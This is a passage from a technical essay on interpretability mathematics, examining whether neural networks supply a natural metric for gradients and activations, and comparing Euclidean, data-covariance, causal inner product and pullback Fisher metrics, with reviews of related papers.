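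Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, so that G = ggᵀ + εI, would break the ties. Salek and Enguehard mention this option and note that very large values of ε lead back to the straight line. But εI is itself a Euclidean metric, and it determines which of the tied paths is selected. For a linear model, a huge number of paths tie under ggᵀ, while ggᵀ + εI selects the straight line for every positive ε, however small.

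The implemented algorithms use other measures of length. For problems with few features, they connect each of many sample points to its nearest neighbours in Euclidean distance and find the shortest path through this network. The length of a step is the Euclidean distance between its two points times the average Euclidean length of the gradient between them. This approximates length under the metric ‖g‖²I, which does make paths through steep regions longer. Path lengths stay the same under rotations, and also when all features are rescaled by the same factor, since doubling distances halves gradients, but they change if only one feature is converted from metres to centimetres.

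For images, the method starts from the straight line and moves its points to reduce an energy. The paper describes this energy as the Euclidean distance from the line plus β times the Euclidean length of the gradient. (The printed formula has a minus sign before β, which would favor steep regions.) Here even a uniform change of scale alters the result unless the user also adjusts β. The paper calls the resulting paths heuristic approximations to geodesics.

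The neighbour method was tested on two interlocking crescents of points with varying amounts of noise. The test measured whether the points with the largest total attributions belonged to the class being explained, and a perfect method would score 0.60. The neighbour method scored 0.531, compared with 0.520 for Occlusion (which hides features one at a time), 0.504 for the energy method, 0.487 for integrated gradients and 0.299 for random scores.

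The test on photographs used 100 images from Pascal VOC 2012, a ConvNext classifier and a black baseline. The researchers hid the highest-scoring pixels and measured the drop in the predicted probability, averaged over different amounts of hiding. The energy method scored 0.27, integrated gradients and gradient times input both scored 0.21, and a random ranking of pixels scored 0.16. On a second measure, based on log-odds, the energy method scored 1.44 and gradient times input was second with 1.28. The paper gives no confidence intervals. The energy method took about 14 minutes per image, compared with a second for integrated gradients. Since it doesn't minimise length under ggᵀ, its advantage is evidence for steering paths away from places where the gradient is large in pixel coordinates, rather than for a metric that the model itself supplies.

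## Does a trained network supply a metric for its hidden layers?

Hidden activations have no shared scale like pixel brightness and no standard units like those for height and weight. Nothing outside the network determines how much a change of 1 in one activation should count relative to a change of 1 in another. If a hidden layer has a natural metric, it has to come from the network's architecture, its training or the function it computes.

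### Rewriting a hidden layer

Suppose a layer produces the activation h, and the next layer begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Take any invertible matrix D, store h' = Dh instead of h, and replace W by W' = WD^(-1). Then

W'h' = WD^(-1)Dh = Wh,

so everything downstream stays the same, including the output. The gradient follows the same law as under an input re-encoding. If q is the gradient of the output with respect to h, the gradient with respect to h' is D^(-T)q.

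The rewriting changes cosines differently for activations and gradients. Suppose a two-unit layer has perpendicular activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) for two inputs, and D multiplies the first unit by 10. The activations become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. If the gradients at the two inputs are also (1, 1) and (1, −1), they become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), with a cosine of −0.98. The rewriting therefore makes the activations almost parallel and the gradients almost opposite without changing what the network computes.

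Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted such matrices into two small trained networks. One was a two-layer network for Digits, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The other was a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, on which it reached 68% accuracy. Cain compensated in the final classifier, so the predictions were identical and the output scores differed only by rounding error, about 0.00001. The cosines between hidden activations were not so stable:

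| Experiment | Mean change in cosine | Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, condition number 20 | 0.08 | 0.63 |

The overlap is the number of neighbours that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. Replacing 2 neighbours out of 10 lowers the overlap to 8/12, or 0.67, so Cain overstates the change by taking 0.72 to mean that 28% of the neighbours changed.

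The condition number of D is the ratio of its greatest stretch to its least. When it is 1, D only rotates and rescales, so no cosine changes. When it was 20, the nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of the activations. Cain chose these matrices, so the results show how far cosines can move while the function stays fixed, not how much they vary between networks trained in practice. Cain compared activations with each other rather than gradients, but the algebra shows that cosines between gradients can change too.

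### What each architecture permits

Multiplying by D adds a step that the original network may have no place for. Under a stricter test, we count only changes that can be made by editing the existing weights. The answer then depends on where in the network we read the activation.

The last step of a language model multiplies the final hidden state by an unembedding matrix to give each word a score. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that any invertible change of this hidden state leaves the word probabilities the same if the unembedding matrix changes to match. Hong's setup has no normalization layer before the unembedding, but most language models have one, and it considerably restricts which changes preserve the probabilities.

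ReLU units allow far fewer transformations than the full set of invertible matrices D. If we multiply the weights w and bias b of a unit max(0, w·x + b) by a positive number c, its output is multiplied by c, and dividing the outgoing weights by c cancels the change. We can also reorder the units. Rotations generally don't work, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. For example, applying ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which a quarter turn takes to (0, 1). If we apply the quarter turn first, (1, −1) becomes (1, 1), which ReLU does not change. A reader's comment on the forum essay *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* cites the general result that reordering and positive scaling are the only changes that preserve a ReLU network's function, except in degenerate networks that a smaller one could replace. The comment adds that training may push real networks close to these exceptions.

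Many recent language models use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of a nonlinear function of g·x and the linear term u·x. We can multiply u by any nonzero number and divide the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output. The number can be negative, so even the sign of a gated neuron's activation is a convention.

Attention heads have the largest freedom. A head decides how much one word should draw on another by computing a query q = W_Q x from the first and a key k = W_K y from the second, and taking the score qᵀk. Replacing W_Q by ΛW_Q and W_K by Λ^(-T)W_K, for any invertible Λ, gives

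(Λq)ᵀ(Λ^(-T)k) = qᵀk.

Queries transform like displacements here and keys like covectors, so the score is a pairing and uses no metric. Yao and colleagues conclude that the network's function does not determine a fixed inner product on query space or key space, since doubling every query and halving every key would change such an inner product but leave the scores the same.

Rotary position encoding, which many language models use, removes most of this freedom. It rotates each pair of coordinates in a query or key by an angle proportional to the word's position, so the score becomes qᵀR(τ)k, where R(τ) is the rotation for words τ positions apart. A change of coordinates must preserve the score at every distance, so if each pair turns at its own speed, the change can only rotate and scale each pair separately. For a head with 128 dimensions, that leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384.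 But the scales can still differ from pair to pair, so cosines and lengths remain arbitrary.

This matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues point out that two copies of a model with the same function can discard different words. They propose measuring the distance between keys by

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂),

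where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries that the model produces. This is the mean squared change in the score when one key replaces the other, and it has the same value in all permitted coordinates. The queries supply the metric for the keys, although someone still has to decide which texts to average over.

The residual stream is where the architecture comes closest to supplying a metric of its own. It is a running list of numbers for each word, which every block of a transformer reads and adds to. Before reading, a block usually applies RMSNorm, which divides the list by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The gains can move into the next weight matrix W, and up to a constant the block then reads Wh/‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the Euclidean length. If we store Dh instead of h, the new matrix W' has to satisfy

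W'Dh = (‖Dh‖/‖h‖) Wh for every h.

The left side is linear in h. As long as W loses no information, the right side is linear only if ‖Dh‖/‖h‖ is the same for every h, so D must be a rotation or reflection times a constant. Conversely, every such D works if we apply it at all depths, ignoring the tiny constant that RMSNorm adds to avoid dividing by zero. (LayerNorm, an older variant, also subtracts the mean of the entries, so a rotation has to leave the direction (1, …, 1) in place as well.)

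| Where the activation is read | Changes the weights can absorb | Do cosines survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Before a purely linear readout | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Queries or keys, ordinary attention | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Queries or keys, rotary encoding | Rotation and scaling of each pair | No |
| ReLU neurons | Reordering and positive scaling | No |
| Gated neurons | Reordering and nonzero scaling | No |
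| Residual stream, gains absorbed | Rotations, reflections and one overall scale | Yes |

Under a rotation Q, the gradient law gives Q^(-T)q = Qq, so gradients and activations in the residual stream rotate together. The cosine between a probe and a steering displacement generally depends on the coordinate system, but it is the same in every permitted version of the stream. This result is specific to the residual stream. Immediately after the gains, we can double one gain and halve the weights applied to that coordinate, which changes the cosines there without changing the network's output.

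A metric singled out by the architecture isn't necessarily the right measure of importance. In the normalization layer, Euclidean length determines how far an added displacement turns the residual stream vector h. Two displacements of equal length at right angles to h turn it by the same angle, but one may change the predicted next word and the other may have no effect.

### Rewritings that need another architecture

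Researchers disagree about whether a rewriting of a network counts if the original architecture cannot express it. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) studies language models with the Jacobian lens, which averages the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at layer ℓ into a matrix J_ℓ. Mazaheri constructs a network with the same outputs in which the stream at each layer ℓ is multiplied by an arbitrary positive number a_ℓ. In a test on Qwen3.5-9B, doubling the stream from layer 20 onwards changed no output score by more than 0.000014, but it exactly doubled the average diagonal entry of J at layer 19. Mazaheri therefore bases no claim on the size of J_ℓ.

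The construction has to put a weight on the path that carries the stream past each block, and a standard transformer has none there. Mazaheri accepts that this changes the architecture, because the function stays the same. Yao and colleagues require less. Their minimum is that a claim about the model must survive every change that the model's own weights can absorb, though researchers may demand more. Comparing the length of the stream at layer 10 with its length at layer 30 meets this minimum, because the one permitted scale factor is the same at both depths, but it fails Mazaheri's test.

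The argument for the wider test is that a claim about a computation shouldn't depend on whether the network's designers happened to include a multiplier. But the same argument supports even wider tests, and it is hard to decide where to stop. *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* allows every smooth, reversible change of coordinates at every layer, including nonlinear ones, and argues that the only structure left near a given point is the rank of the Jacobian between layers. Even sparsity is then uninformative, because every network is sparse in some coordinates. Taken further, the same reasoning would let us merge layers until no hidden activations remained. To describe the inside of a network, we have to stop before that point, and where we stop depends on how general we want the description to be.

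For neurons, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because even the narrow test allows D to scale each unit separately. If the hidden layer consists of ReLU units, a D that mixes them fails the test because it needs an extra linear layer. But scaling alone can change cosines greatly whenever two activations share an active unit. For example, (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.1. Multiplying the first unit by 10 raises it to 0.92, and larger factors bring it as close to 1 as we like.

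### How training settles on coordinates

Training is more likely to produce some versions of a network than others that compute the same function. *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* considers the data, the random initial weights and gradient descent as possible sources of preferred coordinates. It favours the initial weights, because it treats coordinates as suspect if a small change in the weights would overturn them. A commenter replies that initial weights usually come from a normal distribution with the same spread in all directions, which singles out no axes. The distribution does single out a metric, however, because equal spread in all directions has no meaning without one.

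Weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, selects scales directly. Let a ReLU neuron have incoming weights w and outgoing weights u. Rescaling it by c changes its penalty to

c²‖w‖² + ‖u‖²/c²,

which is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. For queries and keys in ordinary attention, the penalty is smallest when W_Q W_Qᵀ = W_K W_Kᵀ, and then only rotations remain free. Without weight decay, gradient descent in small steps keeps ‖w‖² − ‖u‖² almost constant, if w includes the bias, so a neuron's scale partly records how someone initialized it.

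Optimizers that treat each weight separately can also create preferred axes where the architecture has none. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why a few coordinates of the residual stream take unusually large values even though rotating the stream doesn't change the function. They ruled out layer normalization and rounding errors as causes, and tentatively attributed the large values to Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight.

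A trained network has a geometry, but it comes mostly from Euclidean choices that the developer made earlier, such as equal spread at initialization or a sum of squares in the penalty. A different penalty could have led to different scales for the same function.

### Evidence that neuron axes carry meaning

The case for neuron axes became much stronger in 2026. Researchers had largely given up on single neurons because many seemed polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated inputs. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls leading a 2023 project at OpenAI that found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B consider the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation, called poles, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and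 2–4% remain unexplained.

As Cammarata says, the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, relies less on judging whether a neuron's inputs look related and examines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. Shone and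 Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

Another set of axes might be just as readable as the neuron axes, so interpretable neurons alone would not show that the neuron axes are better than others. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe an activation as a combination of a few learned directions. Arora and colleagues find that neurons are as sparse a set of features as these learned directions. The architecture may explain this, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and breaks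 the symmetry under rotation.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's language-modelling loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need under the same loss limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and within the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so sparse use of neurons doesn't guarantee a short explanation of any one prediction.

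### Axes without scales

Even if the neuron axes are the right ones, they don't determine a metric. A metric on n neurons has n(n + 1)/2 independent entries. Treating the axes as perpendicular makes its matrix G diagonal, but the n diagonal entries can still be any positive numbers, and different choices can rank the neurons differently by gradient size.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. If the activation becomes 1,000 times larger and the vector 1,000 times smaller, the contribution is the same. The vector's direction is also the same, so it gives the same evidence about what the neuron means. But a ranking by activation strength can change. One of the weak neurons that Tigges and colleagues switched off could rank among the strongest after this rescaling,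 although removing it would have the same effect as before. Their finding that most influence lies above a neuron's own 97th percentile or below its 3rd is more robust, because positive scaling of a neuron doesn't change its percentiles.

For some purposes, the axes are enough. Attribution patching, for instance, gives a single neuron the same score however its axis is scaled, so it needs no metric once the axes and the two inputs are fixed.

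A researcher who does need lengths could measure a change in neuron activations by the Euclidean length of what it adds to the residual stream. If the output vectors are the columns of a matrix V, this metric is VᵀV, and rescaling a neuron doesn't change the lengths. Its off-diagonal entries are nonzero wherever two output vectors are not perpendicular, so the preferred axes are usually not perpendicular under it either. The metric is also degenerate when a layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, as is usual, because some nonzero changes in activations then add nothing to the stream and so have zero length.

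### The trained weights as the object of study

One objection to this rewriting is that training produces one particular set of weights, and nobody deploys the copy with the factor of 1,000. The lengths and angles in the trained network are facts about that network, even if other networks compute the same function.

Yao and colleagues accept this, but they say that a quantity that changes under a rewriting the architecture permits is a property of the weights and the procedure that produced them, not of the function. Before attributing it to anything more general than one training run, a researcher has to show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs. They observe that researchers rarely do this.

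The distinction seems right, but it still leaves uses for the trained geometry. Someone who monitors or steers a single model can use any cosine that works on that model. The weights also affect further training. Two copies that compute the same function with different weights generally stop matching after a step of ordinary gradient descent, because the step uses a different metric in each. The result of Tigges and colleagues is also some evidence that trained scales are informative. If activation size had nothing to do with importance, removing the weakest 92.2% should have done far more damage.

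A high cosine between the keys of two words cannot be the reason a model treats them alike, because a rewritten copy of the model treats them the same way with a low cosine. The cosine may still be a useful sign of similar treatment in networks trained by a particular recipe, and checking other seeds would show how reliable it is. But runs that share an initialization scheme, a weight penalty and an optimizer also share the Euclidean choices in them, so even perfect agreement between seeds could come from the recipe.

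## Which metrics are available, and what question does each answer?

If neither the architecture nor the training recipe determines a metric, the researcher has to choose one. For any matrix G, the displacement r G^(-1)q / (qᵀG^(-1)q) is the shortest one that raises the score by r, where G defines length. The table below lists the four main candidates. In it, S is the covariance matrix of the inputs or activations over a dataset. C is the covariance matrix of a language model's unembedding vectors, which determine each word's score, with all words weighted equally. H is the same covariance with each word weighted by its current probability, and J is the Jacobian from the activation to the model's final hidden state.

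| Metric | Matrix G | Vector made from q | G after x' = Ax | For a given rise in score, which displacement ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | I | q | Still I, so a different metric unless A preserves lengths | is smallest in the stored coordinates? |
| Data covariance | S^(-1) | Sq | (ASAᵀ)^(-1) | is least unusual in the data? |
| Causal inner product | C | C^(-1)q | A^(-T)CA^(-1) | disturbs the scores least across the vocabulary? |
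| Pullback Fisher | JᵀHJ | (JᵀHJ)^(-1)q | A^(-T)JᵀHJA^(-1) | alters the current prediction least? |

Like the Fisher metric, S and C transform correctly when recomputed after a re-encoding. The Euclidean metric is easiest to defend when something outside the calculation supports it, such as the shared brightness scale of pixels or the normalization in the residual stream. Even then, a small displacement in the stored coordinates may be very unusual in the data or have a large effect on the output.

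### Data covariance: filters and patterns

The covariance matrix S is the average of (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ over the data, where m is the mean. Both factors are displacements, so S becomes ASAᵀ under x' = Ax. An inverse metric transforms the same way, so S can serve as one, turning covectors into vectors, with S^(-1) as the metric. If the features are uncorrelated, a change of one standard deviation in any of them has length 1 in this metric. The vector Sq equals Cov[x, q·x], the covariance of each feature with the linear score q·x. Dividing Sq by the variance of the score gives the average difference in x that goes with a difference of 1 in the score, as estimated by linear regression.

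Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why this vector can differ greatly from the gradient. Suppose one channel of a brain recording contains a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and another contains only the heartbeat, x₂ = d. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the best linear decoder has weights w = (1, −1), which are also its gradient. Someone who ranked channels by the size of their weights would conclude that both contain the signal equally. But if s and d are uncorrelated, the entries of Sw are Cov[x₁, s] = Var(s) and Cov[x₂, s] = 0, so Sw points along (1, 0), the direction of the channel that contains the signal.

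Haufe and colleagues call w a filter and Sw a pattern. The filter extracts the signal from the channels, and the pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A brain–computer interface needs a good filter, but a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern.

Their next example has two classes with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and correlated noise. The second channel has the same average in both classes, and its correlation with the class label is only 0.04, compared with 0.83 for the first channel. The optimal linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 with weights proportional to (1, 2), so it gives the larger weight to the channel with no information about the class. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

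For a decoder with several outputs ŝ = Wᵀx, they prove that exactly one matrix of patterns lets us write x = Aŝ + ε with the remainder ε uncorrelated with the outputs:

A = S W Cov(ŝ)^(-1).

With one output, this reduces to Sw divided by the output's variance, so the pattern is proportional to the filter w exactly when w is an eigenvector of S. This is slightly different from their claim that filters can stand in for patterns only if the channels are uncorrelated. For example, the channels are uncorrelated when S = diag(4, 1), but the filter (1, 1) has a pattern proportional to (4, 1).

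The same relation connects two common ways of steering a language model. If a label y is 1 for texts with some concept and 0 for the rest, and a fraction π of the texts have it, then

Cov[x, y] = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept. A probe β fitted to the label by ordinary least squares satisfies Sβ = Cov[x, y]. Subtracting the two averages therefore gives the same direction as converting this probe with the data covariance, while adding β itself uses the Euclidean metric. The identity holds only without regularization. As Yao and colleagues point out, a penalty on the sum of the probe's squared weights makes the fit depend on the coordinates again.

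Patterns can mislead readers who take them as descriptions of the model. In the heartbeat example, the pattern is zero for channel 2, but the decoder would return s + d without that channel. A pattern can also be nonzero for an input the model ignores. If the clinic's model used only height, patients with higher scores would still tend to be heavier, so the pattern would have a nonzero entry for weight.

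### From patterns to PatternAttribution

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, apply patterns to each unit of a network. They point out that what a linear unit has to cancel largely determines the direction of its weights. If the heartbeat reached channel 2 twice as strongly, the decoder would need weights of (1, −0.5), but the pattern would still be (1, 0). For a unit with output y = w·x, their covariance rule is

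a = Cov[x, y] / Var(y) = Sw / (wᵀSw).

This is the formula for the shortest displacement that raises y by 1 when S^(-1) is the metric. Their method PatternAttribution scores input i by wᵢaᵢ. The scores are the terms of the pairing w·a, which equals 1, and in the heartbeat example they are 1 and 0. Gradient times input would give s + d and −d, so the heartbeat would appear in both scores. PatternAttribution gives no credit to a feature with zero weight, which avoids one of the two errors above, but it still gives none to the channel that cancels the noise. In a deep network, the method runs backpropagation with the products wᵢaᵢ in place of the weights.

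A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever y is negative, so it has to cancel distractions only among inputs with y > 0. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues therefore refine the method for these units by computing separate patterns for positive and negative y. The matrix that turns w into a pattern is then generally not symmetric, so it no longer strictly corresponds to a metric.

They tested the patterns on VGG-16, an image classifier. In one test, they subtracted each unit's estimated signal from its input and measured how well a linear function of the remainder could predict the unit's output. The raw weights did little better than random directions in the higher layers, and the learned patterns did much better. This test favours the covariance rule, because the researchers derived that rule by requiring zero covariance between the remainder and the output. However, they measured the result on 50,000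 new images.

A more independent test replaced the highest-scoring patches of an image with their average colour and tracked the classifier's confidence. The version with two patterns per unit lowered the confidence fastest, by a large margin. The plain covariance rule did quite poorly, so PatternAttribution's success on this test is not evidence for S^(-1) as a metric on its own.

### The causal inner product

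In a language model, the probability of word y is proportional to exp(λ·γ_y), where λ is the final hidden state and γ_y is the word's unembedding vector. Although γ_y is called a vector, it is a covector, because it turns a hidden state into a score. The difference γ_queen − γ_king is also a covector, and applying it to a change in λ gives the resulting change in the log-odds of "queen" over "king".

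Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, look for a metric that reflects meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, as gender and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A displacement that makes the output more feminine should not affect the choice between English and French. Their causal inner product makes the covectors of causally separable concepts perpendicular. If u_W and u_Z are the covectors of two such concepts, W and Z, the displacement made from u_W has zero pairing with u_Z, so it does not change Z.

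Finding this inner product directly would take the covectors of a huge number of concepts. They rely instead on an assumption about words drawn at random from the vocabulary, each with equal probability. Learning that such a word is French should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The metric then follows in three steps:

1. Let v_W and v_Z be the displacements that change two separable concepts. By the assumption, v_W·γ and v_Z·γ are uncorrelated over random words, so v_WᵀCv_Z = 0.
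2. Suppose there are d mutually separable concepts, where d is the dimension of the hidden state, and their covectors are independent. The covector Cv_W then has a pairing of zero with the displacement for every other concept, and so does u_W.
3. Only one direction has this property, so Cv_W is a multiple of u_W, and v_W is a multiple of C^(-1)u_W.

This metric and the previous one both come from a covariance matrix. S multiplies the gradient directly because it is a covariance of points, whereas C must be inverted first because it is a covariance of covectors.

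The argument determines a direction for each of the d concepts but leaves free d positive numbers that set the concepts' relative lengths. For LLaMA-2 7B, d is 4,096. Park, Choe and Veitch set all of these numbers to 1, which gives C, and say that they have no principle for choosing them. The choice affects any gradient that mixes several concepts, but not one that corresponds to a single concept.

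For evidence, they estimated covectors for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 from pairs of words such as "add" and "adds". Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related concepts, such as different verb endings, were not. The Euclidean inner product also worked fairly well on this model. On Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product failed to reflect meaning, but the causal inner product still did.

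### Does whitening produce the orthogonality by itself?

Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that we should expect concepts to be nearly perpendicular here, whatever the model has learned. Measuring angles with C^(-1) is the same as whitening the unembedding vectors, which means changing coordinates so that their covariance becomes the identity matrix. Whitening could make all the words perpendicular if the vocabulary had no more words than the hidden state has dimensions. Real vocabularies are larger (LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens), but random directions in high dimensions are still nearly perpendicular. In n dimensions, their cosines average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.

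They reran the code from a follow-up paper that applies the same inner product to hierarchies of concepts, such as animals and mammals. The expected right angles appeared, but they also appeared in three cases where the theory gives no reason for them:

- Joy came out roughly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.
- Categories filled with unrelated words had the same geometry as real ones.
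- So did real categories when random numbers replaced the trained unembedding vectors.

The pairs of concepts that were not perpendicular in LLaMA-2 are also inconclusive. If all whitened word vectors were perpendicular and equally long, "adds" minus "add" and "adding" minus "add" would have a cosine of 1/2, because both subtract "add". Park, Choe and Veitch observe that English–French has a large inner product with French–German but a very small one with German–Spanish, which shares no language with it. Random vectors would produce this pattern too, to the extent that the lists share French words.

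Their steering experiment adds less than it appears to because it measures the same near-zero inner product again. They added a multiple of C^(-1)u_W for male–female to the hidden state, and the log-odds of "queen" over "king" rose while those of "King" over "king" stayed almost constant. Log-odds are linear in the final hidden state, so the change for "King" over "king" is exactly that multiple times the inner product of the two covectors.

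In their main criticism, Golechha and colleagues correctly argue that right angles alone cannot confirm that C is the right metric. But they go too far in saying that steering in both directions becomes impossible if opposites look perpendicular. For a two-valued concept, subtracting the displacement reverses the effect of adding it.

C can still be useful without any claim about concepts. The quantity vᵀCv is the variance, over the whole vocabulary, of the change v·γ_y in each word's score, so moving along C^(-1)q disturbs the scores least for a given effect. This variance weights all words equally, including thousands that have almost no chance of coming next. Park, Nief and colleagues raise a related objection, that log-odds are not probabilities, since the log-odds of "King" over "king" can stay constant while both words lose probability to a third.

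### Deriving the pullback Fisher metric

The Fisher metric weights words by their probability. To derive it, write the log-probability of word y as λ·γ_y − A(λ), where A(λ) = log Σ exp(λ·γ_y) makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the hidden state moves by u, the log-probability of y changes by u·γ_y − A(λ + u) + A(λ). Averaging the negative of this change over the original prediction p gives the KL divergence:

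KL(p_λ‖p_(λ+u)) = A(λ + u) − A(λ) − u·γ̄,

where γ̄ is the average unembedding vector under p. The first derivative of A is γ̄, so the first-order terms cancel. The second derivative is

H = Σ p(y)(γ_y − γ̄)(γ_y − γ̄)ᵀ,

the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the model's prediction. To second order, then,

KL ≈ ½ uᵀHu.

Swapping the two distributions gives the same expression, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter for small changes.

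Steering usually happens at an earlier layer. A displacement v there moves the final hidden state by about Jv, so the divergence is approximately

½ vᵀGv, with G = JᵀHJ.

The curvature of the layers in between drops out, because it enters only through the first-order terms, which cancel. A probe β on the final hidden state becomes the covector q = Jᵀβ at the earlier layer, and G^(-1)q gives the direction that changes the probe's score by a given amount with the least KL divergence. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive this metric for steering in *FishBack* and observe that it is the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix from optimization, taken with respect to activations instead of weights. In practice, G often needs damping before it has a usable inverse.

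Under the coordinate change x' = Ax, the Jacobian J becomes JA^(-1), so G transforms as a metric. Changing the coordinates of the final hidden state changes both J and H, but these changes cancel in G.

The KL divergence in this derivation covers the whole prediction, including the change the researcher wants. Wang and colleagues prove that minimizing it also minimizes the off-target change if the prediction factorizes into the concept and everything else. This requires the log-odds between the two words to be the same for every pair that expresses the concept, such as "run" and "runs" or "walk" and "walks". Real predictions meet this condition only approximately.

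H and C differ only in how they weight words. H = C when the model gives every word the same probability, as it does at λ = 0, where all scores are equal. The metric behind the causal inner product is therefore the Fisher metric of the final hidden state at a uniform prediction. Park, Choe and Veitch apply this metric to every context.

With only two possible words, raising the log-odds by 1 gives a divergence of about ½p(1 − p) under the Fisher metric, where p is the probability of one of the words. This is 0.125 at p = 0.5 and 0.005 at p = 0.99. The exact divergences are 0.120 and 0.0037 if the likelier word gains. Under C, the value is 0.125 in both cases. Shifting the log-odds hardly changes the prediction when the model is already almost certain, and only H reflects this. Adding words to the vocabulary that the model practically never predicts would change C but barely affect H.

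### What Chentsov's theorem establishes

A theorem by Chentsov is the usual argument that the Fisher metric is more than one option among many. It concerns probabilities directly. For a small change δ in a list of probabilities p, the Fisher metric gives the squared length

Σ δₐ² / pₐ,

which equals uᵀHu when δ results from moving the hidden state by u.

Suppose we use a fair coin toss, independent of the model, to split the outcome "queen" into "queen, heads" and "queen, tails". The toss adds no information about the original probabilities, so the split should not alter the length of a change in them. If the probability of "queen" rises from 0.20 to 0.22, its term in the sum is 0.02²/0.2 = 0.002. After the split, there are two terms of 0.01²/0.1, which also add up to 0.002. But the contribution of "queen" to the sum of squared changes falls from 0.0004 to 0.0002.

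*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) states the theorem as follows: up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only metric on finite probability distributions that is invariant under all such splits. The core of the proof is short:

1. At the uniform distribution on n outcomes, relabelling the outcomes makes no difference. Since the entries of δ add up to zero, the squared length must have the form αₙ Σ δₐ².
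2. Splitting each outcome into m equal parts gives the uniform distribution on nm outcomes and turns each δₐ into m changes of δₐ/m. The length stays the same only if αₙₘ = mαₙ. Exchanging n and m gives αₙₘ = nαₘ, so αₙ = cn for some constant c.
3. If pₐ = kₐ/N for whole numbers kₐ, splitting each outcome a into kₐ equal parts gives the uniform distribution on N outcomes. The squared length there is cN Σ δₐ²/kₐ, which equals c Σ δₐ²/pₐ.
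4. Continuity extends the formula to all other probabilities.

The theorem rests on invariance under splitting and relabelling, not on coordinate independence. A researcher may reject that invariance because relabelling ignores what words mean. If "large" and "tiny" are equally likely, an invariant metric assigns the same length to moving one per cent of probability from "big" to "large" as to moving it from "big" to "tiny". Someone who considers the second change worse needs a different metric on predictions. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) describes another approach, which picks a metric to suit the optimization problem, from a family that includes the Euclidean and Fisher metrics.

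The classical theorem also requires the metric to be defined on all finite distributions at once. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, notes that later generalizations leave open whether an individual model could have some other natural metric. He proves a version for exponential families, which include the softmax with λ as its parameter. His proof assumes, roughly, that taking n independent draws multiplies squared lengths by n and that replacing the draws with their average γ leaves those lengths unchanged. This version is closer to the case of a single language model with a fixed vocabulary, but it still covers only the final hidden state.

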